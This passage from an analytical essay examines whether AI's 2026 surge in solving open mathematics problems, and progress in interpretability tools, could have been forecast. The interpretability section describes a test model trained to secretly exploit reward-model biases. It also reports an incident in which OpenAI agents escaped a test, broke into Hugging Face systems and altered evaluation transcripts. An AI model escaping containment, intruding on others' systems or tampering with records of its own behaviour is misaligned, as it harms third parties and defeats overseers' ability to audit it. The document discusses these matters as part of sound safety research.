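Bloom's list, by contrast, shows almost no progress over the same period. Willems, who tracks the Erdős database, recorded only one change to "resolved" in the 38 days before 17 October, although OpenAI's mass release fell within them. The dates show when somebody updated the database rather than when a problem was solved, so a forecaster who relied on it that month might have concluded that AI had stalled.

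### Whether ability jumped

A surge in solved problems does not have to mean a surge in ability. AI might have improved steadily until famous problems came within reach, or people might simply have tried it on more problems. Success rates help to separate these explanations, but only if researchers report their failures. Four sets of attempts have a known or approximate total:

| Date (2026) | Problems | Tried | Solved | Share |
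|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Erdős problems, by a team led by Google DeepMind | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| May | Erdős problems written in formal logic, by another DeepMind team | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| August | Epoch AI's open problems, by any AI | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| October | Open problems chosen by OpenAI | about 4,000 | 372, about 234 of them fully | 9%, or 6% fully |

The January team also found forgotten solutions to nine more problems. The August figure comes from a comment on the newsletter Understanding AI, and the commenter adds that the three solved problems were among the less interesting ones. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) confirms the October total.

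These shares do not show an obvious break in the spring. Counting only full solutions, the odds of success rose by a factor of about 4.6 from January to May and by a further factor of 2.4 from May to October. However, the October problems included some of the most important in mathematics, while many Erdős problems had attracted little attention. The figures therefore probably understate how much AI improved after May.

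The choice of problems can greatly change a success rate. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, about five times its October figure. In another small trial, dlscience picked 20 conjectures that a language model had rated as especially tractable, and GPT-5.4 claimed to settle six. The problems in a benchmark can also change after it is published. According to its *FrontierMath* page, Epoch AI removed one problem from its collection of unsolved problems in March because no solution would have been worth publishing, and another in July because "in hindsight" it was not notable enough. Such decisions may be right, but if people judge a problem easy because AI has just solved it, removing it makes AI look less capable than it is.

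More effort explains part of the surge. Bloom had been surprised that most new solutions to Erdős problems came from hobbyists and students, despite the attention of several AI companies. In October OpenAI tried nearly six times as many problems as the January team and solved them at about 16 times the rate, so it got 93 times as many results. At the January team's rate, OpenAI would have gotten about 23 results, though this comparison is rough because the problems differed.

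Extra spending on each problem explains much less. The May team reported a cost of "a few hundred dollars" per problem. If each attempt cost $300, including the failures, the total was about $12,000 per solution. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate $100 to $1,000 per result in October. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total was about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent. The result on the Riemann hypothesis was an exception, because OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for it.

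The August results appeared to cost even less. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a statement from OpenAI that put the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at about $2,000, or $200 per solution. But Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. The same commenter on Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the problems it tried. At those rates, a solution would cost $4,000 to $20,000, close to the May figure.

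So the cost of a solution stayed in roughly the same range while the problems became much harder, which is strong evidence of a large improvement in ability. It does not show that the improvement was sudden, and two findings suggest that it was partly gradual. First, the results often combined known methods. The October paper on the Riemann hypothesis describes its contribution as making two existing techniques work together. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite trick of his in OpenAI's solutions to two unrelated problems. Second, the new ability was broad. Only 21% of the October results were counterexamples, although the May and July results both were, and a forecaster could reasonably have thought from those that AI was good only at finding counterexamples. In djbinder's count of the 300 most-discussed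 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results from the past decade.

This evidence best fits fast, fairly continuous improvement that produced a jump in the number of famous problems solved. A direct test would be to give older models many attempts at each of the October problems. If last year's models occasionally solved some of them, the improvement was probably gradual. If they never did, a jump in ability would be more likely, though the test could still have missed rare successes.

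### What was on record before May

The mathematician Daniel Litt's forecasts are especially useful because he followed AI closely, gave numbers and later said he had changed his mind. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to autonomously write papers as good as the best of 2025 at a cost similar to a human expert's. He offered three-to-one odds, which imply a 25% chance that AI would succeed.

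In a January 2026 interview with Epoch AI, Litt still put the chance at around 25% or a little higher. He said that the open problems AI had solved so far were about as hard as easy or middling Olympiad problems. He gave a 15% chance that one of the existing approaches to the Riemann hypothesis would work within ten years, and predicted that AI would solve no Millennium problem by itself in that time. If the 15% is spread evenly over the decade, it implies about a 1.4% chance by the date of the proof. The prediction about Millennium problems is harder to score, because Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis.

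Litt soon revised his view, and by February he expected to lose the bet, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). He said his view had changed slowly over the preceding year. That was three months before the unit-distance result and nine months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so his revision was a real warning. But it was about what AI would do by 2030 and gave no reason to expect so much within the year.

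Traders in the prediction market on the bet gave AI better odds than Litt had, but the price did not indicate that the change was close. In October 2025 the price in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) implied a 63% chance that AI would succeed by March 2030. A copy of the market from December shows 56%, and one from April 2026 shows 63% again. The price was no higher in April than in October, although the first original AI solutions to Erdős problems had appeared since December. Spread evenly over the time remaining, the April price implied about a 12% chance within six months.

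Benchmark trends pointed to much faster progress. During the January interview, one of Epoch's researchers said that extrapolating FrontierMath scores would probably bring them close to the maximum by the end of the following year. Litt replied that this would not be relevant to the open-ended search for new mathematical examples they had been discussing. The forecast was, if anything, too cautious, since models reached 94% by September 2026. The trend made higher scores foreseeable, but nobody had shown how scores on problems with known answers translated into solutions to open problems.

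The strongest sign came in February, when the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with AI. The questions were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. OpenAI solved five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the attempt a "chaotic sprint" with poor methodology, and eWeek argued that a more careful effort would do better.

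Some people read First Proof as a sign of much more to come. After analysing the results, Litt wrote that the technology was very likely "bigger than the computer". Quanta Magazine compared the results to finishing graduate school, but its April article also said that no single AI result was a world-beating breakthrough, and quoted Terence Tao on "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Both descriptions were fair at the time. First Proof's ten questions could show that AI was ready for some research, but not how close it was to solving famous problems.

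The closest forecast in that article came from Ernest Ryu, who had used ChatGPT in October 2025 to help prove that a well-known optimisation method from 1983 converges. Ryu expected "really impressive, substantial discoveries" within a year, or within two or three model releases. The unit-distance result came five weeks after the article. Ryu had by then taken a job at OpenAI, so he may have known more than outsiders, though he also had a reason to be optimistic.

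Wouter van Doorn had acted even earlier, on a much vaguer warning. In 2024, while language models were still worse than him at mathematics, he took six months off work to finish projects that he wanted to be his own. He did not know whether AI would overtake him in one year or five, but he did not need to know that to decide to take the time off.

### Waiting for the wrong signs

In January Litt also said that he would be convinced AI was approaching high-quality research if he saw a new and interesting definition, a sign of taste in choosing questions, or the beginnings of a new theory or technique. He had seen none of these. They were sensible precursors to look for, since human mathematicians usually need such abilities to make major advances.

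AI went on to solve major problems while still lacking at least one of these abilities. In July, just after the Jacobian result, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg that machines were "abysmal" at asking questions. He also said that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because it tended to fill gaps with plausible nonsense. Eleven weeks later OpenAI released its 199-page proof about the zeros of the Riemann function, and a computer has checked it. Buzzard had identified a real weakness, but nobody could infer from it how long it would last.

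Litt's other observations were better guides. He thought many problems remained unsolved only for lack of attention, because perhaps ten people in the world understood the question. His example was an unsolved problem about a mathematical object called M23, which he thought mathematicians would solve if the US government spent a substantial part of its roughly $200 million yearly mathematics budget on it. In August a human team working with AI solved it. One member said it would probably be "practically impossible" to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. Litt was right that more effort could solve the problem, but he did not foresee how much less that effort would soon cost.

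The October result on the Riemann hypothesis was a much better precursor of the final proof. One mathematician in Proofs and Prompts had thought of the result as "complete science fiction", and another, Frank Calegari, wrote that nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the full hypothesis. Anyone who took Calegari's view seriously had reason to think that the full proof might be close. It came about six weeks later. Planet Musings notes that Anthropic had also reported progress on the hypothesis in August and September, which would extend the warning to two or three months.

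Forecasters can also overreact after a jump. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, an analysis of discoveries in several fields, quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki's August 2026 prediction that AI would solve about 99% of current mathematical questions by the end of the year. By early December, djbinder's count had reached 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems, which is a large share but far below 99%.

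### Similar signs in other fields

First Proof is easy to pick out as a warning now that the surge has happened. A fairer judgement also requires looking at fields where AI produced promising early results but no similar surge followed.

Optimisation is the clearest example. In January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that a simple model had improved on the best known results for all five optimisation problems they tried, at very little cost. This result looks at least as promising as First Proof. But *How much has discovery accelerated?* examined seven long-running measures of algorithmic progress up to August and found no clear change of pace. Stockfish, a chess program, was still gaining about 50 rating points a year. AI had contributed five records to a contest in training a small language model quickly, but these made up only a small share of the progress.

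Theoretical advances may not affect such measures for a long time. OpenAI's October release included a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout science and engineering. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, does not expect anyone to use it soon. AI companies may also be keeping some of their best algorithms secret, so the public record could understate progress in this field.

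Physics had an early success at almost the same time as First Proof. On 13 February OpenAI published a paper on certain interactions between gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. Physicists had long thought these interactions impossible, and GPT-5.2 proposed a formula for them. Later in the year Anthropic reported that its models had solved a very hard calculation in quantum field theory. A physicist on Planet Musings called this a significant achievement that surprised experts, but did not think it led to any fundamental insight by itself.

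One explanation is that mathematicians rarely need new data. *The Scientific Challenge Atlas*, a project by MICDE at the University of Michigan, separates problems that reasoning and computation could solve from those that need new experiments. Better reasoning could help with the first kind right away, but the second would still need measurements. This may explain some of the difference between mathematics and physics, but it does not explain optimisation, where a computer can test most improvements immediately.

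The discovery of software vulnerabilities did speed up sharply. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. AI found at least 18 of those 39. *How much has discovery accelerated?* suggests that heavy spending on the search for vulnerabilities may explain part of the difference between fields. If so, forecasters should track spending as well as AI abilities.

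A rule that predicted a surge whenever AI produced its first original results in a field would therefore have been right about mathematics but, so far, wrong about optimisation and physics. Three fields are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and optimisation or physics could still surge. But someone applying the rule in February 2026 would have had no good way to tell which of the three predictions to act on first.

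## Whether sudden progress in interpretability could be foreseen

People could date the mathematics surge of 2026 because a conjecture is either settled or open. Interpretability has no comparable list of open problems and no agreed score, so anyone forecasting a jump must first choose what to measure.

### Four ways to measure progress

As a language model processes text, each layer produces activations, long lists of numbers that the next layer uses. If an explanation captures what is in an activation, someone should be able to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Researchers score the result with this formula:

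share of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean activation scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1.

Researchers can also put the rebuilt activations back into the model and check how well it still predicts text. The same result can look excellent or poor, depending on the comparison. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, rises to 2.3 with the rebuilt activations, and rises to 10 if researchers set the activations to zero. The rebuilt activations then recover 7.7 of the 8 units of loss that zeroing adds, or 96%. But if each tenfold increase in training computation lowers the loss by about 11%, going from 2.0 to 2.3 is like training the model with a sixteenth of the computation.

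Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, expressed the performance lost by using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many rarely active parts, as an equivalent reduction in training computation. Inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders then available at a single layer usually made a model perform no better than one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation.

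Another approach is to plant a flaw in a model and see whether an auditor can find it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a model trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, for example by putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind these habits. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with a new tool that turns activations into text, and in under 3% without that tool, even when it had other interpretability tools.

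The full paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the results depend on the rules of the test. Auditors who could search only the text from the model's initial training did well without the tool, because that text included an invented study describing the biases. An earlier version of the test used a different auditor, so the two sets of results do not form a trend.

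A tool can pass such a test and still be unnecessary if something simpler works as well. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared how well sparse autoencoders and linear probes detect harmful requests. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations trained to recognise one property. The probes did almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of request. The sparse autoencoders did worse, and the team cut back its work on them.

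Interpretability also seems to have played no part in the main investigations of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) found no mention of interpretability in the 142 pages of reports by OpenAI and the outside evaluator METR. METR relied on about 1,300 transcripts, although the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated. METR had no access to the main model, so it could not have examined that model's activations.

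Anthropic's text tool can require a lot of compute because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Reading a single layer at every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating five million tokens. But the tool may also reduce the number of attempts an auditor needs for each success, from more than 33 at a success rate below 3% to about eight at 13%.

One practical way to define a jump is to test auditors on a fixed set of models with planted flaws, give them a fixed budget, and compare their results with those of the best simple method. If auditors without access to the training data went from finding 15% of the flaws to 80% within a year, most people would probably call that a jump. But expressing its size in years of earlier progress would require several years of results from the same test.

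### From features to sentences

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei (2025), the head of Anthropic, recalls that early work on language models was held up because researchers could understand a few individual neurons, but most responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. They settled on superposition as the explanation, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons.

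Sparse dictionary learning tries to separate these combinations. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation as a sum:

activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ... + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activity, called a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. Training reduces the error in the sum plus a penalty on the total of the f values. The penalty pushes most f values to zero. Ideally, each remaining feature stands for something a person can recognise, such as hesitation or a genre of music.

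In October 2023, Anthropic published a detailed study of about 4,000 features in a model with only one layer. By May 2024, it had found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Strengthening the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

A forecaster could have seen signs of both steps. The basic technique already existed in signal processing, and in its 2022 work on superposition, Anthropic had suggested looking for this kind of decomposition. Other researchers reached the same method at about the same time, so it could clearly be found from what was already known. The 2024 step was easier to foresee than the first because it mostly applied the method on a much larger scale.

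Attribution graphs followed in March 2025. They link features to show how one leads to another. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin". These graphs needed features to link, so sparse dictionary learning was a precursor. Researchers had also traced similar connections by hand in image-recognition networks, where wheels below the body of a car activated a car detector. But the graphs took a lot of manual work, and their developers reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

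The text tool of May 2026, called a natural language autoencoder, uses two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words, and the other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt activation more accurate. The reward does not require the descriptions to be readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on readable examples. Another Claude model wrote these examples by reading passages of text and imagining what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each passage. After this first stage, the share of variance explained in the activations was about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

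The tool helped solve a problem with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user's first language as Russian, well before it wrote any Russian. This led researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design three years before Anthropic's tool appeared. *LatentQA* had trained a model to answer questions about activations, using cases where researchers already knew the answers. Chalnev independently built a closely related tool at about the same time as Anthropic. Someone following this work could reasonably have expected a general translator, but would have had little basis for predicting that it would arrive in 2026 rather than 2025 or 2028.

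How much the tool improved also depends on the measure. Its descriptions of the text that the model was reading often included false details, and the rate of these errors stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved. A forecaster who followed only the reconstruction score would have missed this.

### Forecasts and how they stand

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that interpretability was on the verge of a major success. He said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years it would become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, like an MRI scan. That period ends between 2030 and 2035, so it is too early to score the forecast. He also set a nearer goal for Anthropic, that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He gave no probability of reaching this target and did not define "reliably" or "most".

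The nearer goal looks unlikely to be met on time. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks. It now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses tools that do this for monitoring, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

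Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, when *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring the results. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, who also led the study of grokking on a 113-hour clock, has been more doubtful than Amodei about the long term. According to *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), Nanda does not expect any current line of research, including interpretability, to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. So far events fit Nanda's view better, but they do not refute Amodei's longer-term forecast.

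In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. A famous neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cats and cars, which seemed arbitrary, but Cammarata thinks it was detecting a V shape they share. In later networks with better designs, but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. If this holds for large language models, researchers could study neurons directly without first splitting up their activity, and progress could speed up abruptly.

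Other specialists are not convinced. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings are understood by anyone. Hilton and Cammarata may partly be using different measures, since a researcher could know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together to produce an answer.

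*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites evidence from Goodfire that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that a few neurons account for most of the model's performance at any moment. But by the same rough conversion as before, a 2.9% rise is like losing over 40% of the training computation, so the weak activations may still matter a good deal.

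### What the forecasting methods would have said

Trend extrapolation would have worked badly because researchers keep changing what they measure. The number of features found rose about 8,000-fold between October 2023 and May 2024. At that pace it would have passed 200 billion by early 2025, whereas Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. By then researchers were less interested in finding more features than in using them. Extrapolation is more useful within one method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the reconstruction score rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of training steps, which would help predict later scores but not the next method.

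A base rate is possible but very uncertain. One simple rule, due to the mathematician Laplace, starts by treating every yearly success rate as equally plausible. After n years without a success, it gives:

chance of a success within the next m years = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

Amodei dates the start of mechanistic interpretability research to 2014. In the 12 years since, it has not produced a reliable way to diagnose problems in models, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a 28% chance (5 ÷ 18) that it will do so within five more years. Counting only the five years since work on language models began in 2021 raises the estimate to 45% (5 ÷ 11). Neither estimate accounts for changes in funding or in AI itself.

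Critical slowing down is even less suitable, because interpretability scores have no stable level to return to after a disturbance, and the field has only a handful of comparable results.

Precursors did better, since the parts of each new tool existed before the tool. But a precursor can appear without the advance it seems to predict, as Howe found with the trap language, where a component formed but the ability never followed. In mid-2024, sparse autoencoders had a clear theory behind them, worked on a commercial model and had attracted several laboratories. Those signs preceded attribution graphs, but they also preceded DeepMind's disappointing comparison with probes. They showed that more tools were likely, but not that the tools would be reliable.

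The signs that Kuhn associated with a scientific revolution are all present. Researchers have results that their methods handle badly, two leading teams have given up or postponed the field's original aim, and Cammarata has proposed a rival theory. But the same signs once appeared in the study of the Moon's orbit, and no revolution followed. The changes of aim also may not reflect doubt. Lindsey attributes Anthropic's change partly to greater demand for interpretability, because recent models do more reasoning without writing it down and the company needs to investigate their misbehaviour.

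Forecasters could get a better leading indicator by repeating the planted-flaw test with each new generation of AI auditors, keeping the flawed models and the tools the same. A rising success rate would show that better AI was making existing tools more useful. Forecasters could then ask specialists for the probability that the rate will pass a given level by a given date. That forecast would be much easier to score than one about Amodei's goal.

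### Whether automated research would bring a jump

One reason to expect a sudden advance is that AI could do much of the research. A large model may have millions of features, far too many for people to examine. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a system in which language models write and score explanations of the features. Experiments on a network also need no laboratory or new measurements of nature, and a researcher with the weights can repeat them exactly. If AI becomes as good at designing these experiments as it has become at mathematics, thousands of AI systems could study one model at once.

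Automated auditing has already begun on a small scale. In Anthropic's planted-flaw test, one AI model did the auditing and another graded its reports. tsogt (2026) argues in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* that weaker models can interpret stronger ones. If that is right, developers would not need to trust a new model to explain itself.

The main objection is that interpretations are harder to check than proofs. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so an AI system can try thousands of bad ideas and keep the one that works. But a plausible explanation of a neural network may be wrong. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that several common methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

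If checking explanations remains slow, speeding up the rest of the research has a limited effect. Suppose a project spends half its time producing explanations and half checking them. If AI makes producing them 100 times faster but checking them no faster, the whole project is only about twice as fast.

Some checks can be automated, however. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a description suggesting that Claude planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted the edit into a change in the model's activations, and found that the rhyme changed to match about half the time. They also rewrote 11 tests to look more like real use. In every case, this either lowered the tool's estimate of how often Claude suspected a test or left it unchanged, as it should if the tool was detecting real suspicion. AI researchers could run huge numbers of such experiments,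 and could plant flaws in many models to see which tools find them.

These checks cover only part of the problem. An auditor that finds a planted flaw may miss one that arose naturally, and researchers can change an activation without having found everything relevant in it. The models would also be changing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the same advance in AI could provide better researchers but also give them more to explain.

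Sudden progress is more likely in finding problems than in ruling them out. If a tool points to a suspected flaw, researchers can check it by looking for the training data behind it or trying to reproduce the behaviour. If the tool finds nothing, the model may be safe or the tool may have missed something. In a passage Henry quotes, Nanda writes that interpretability may demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".
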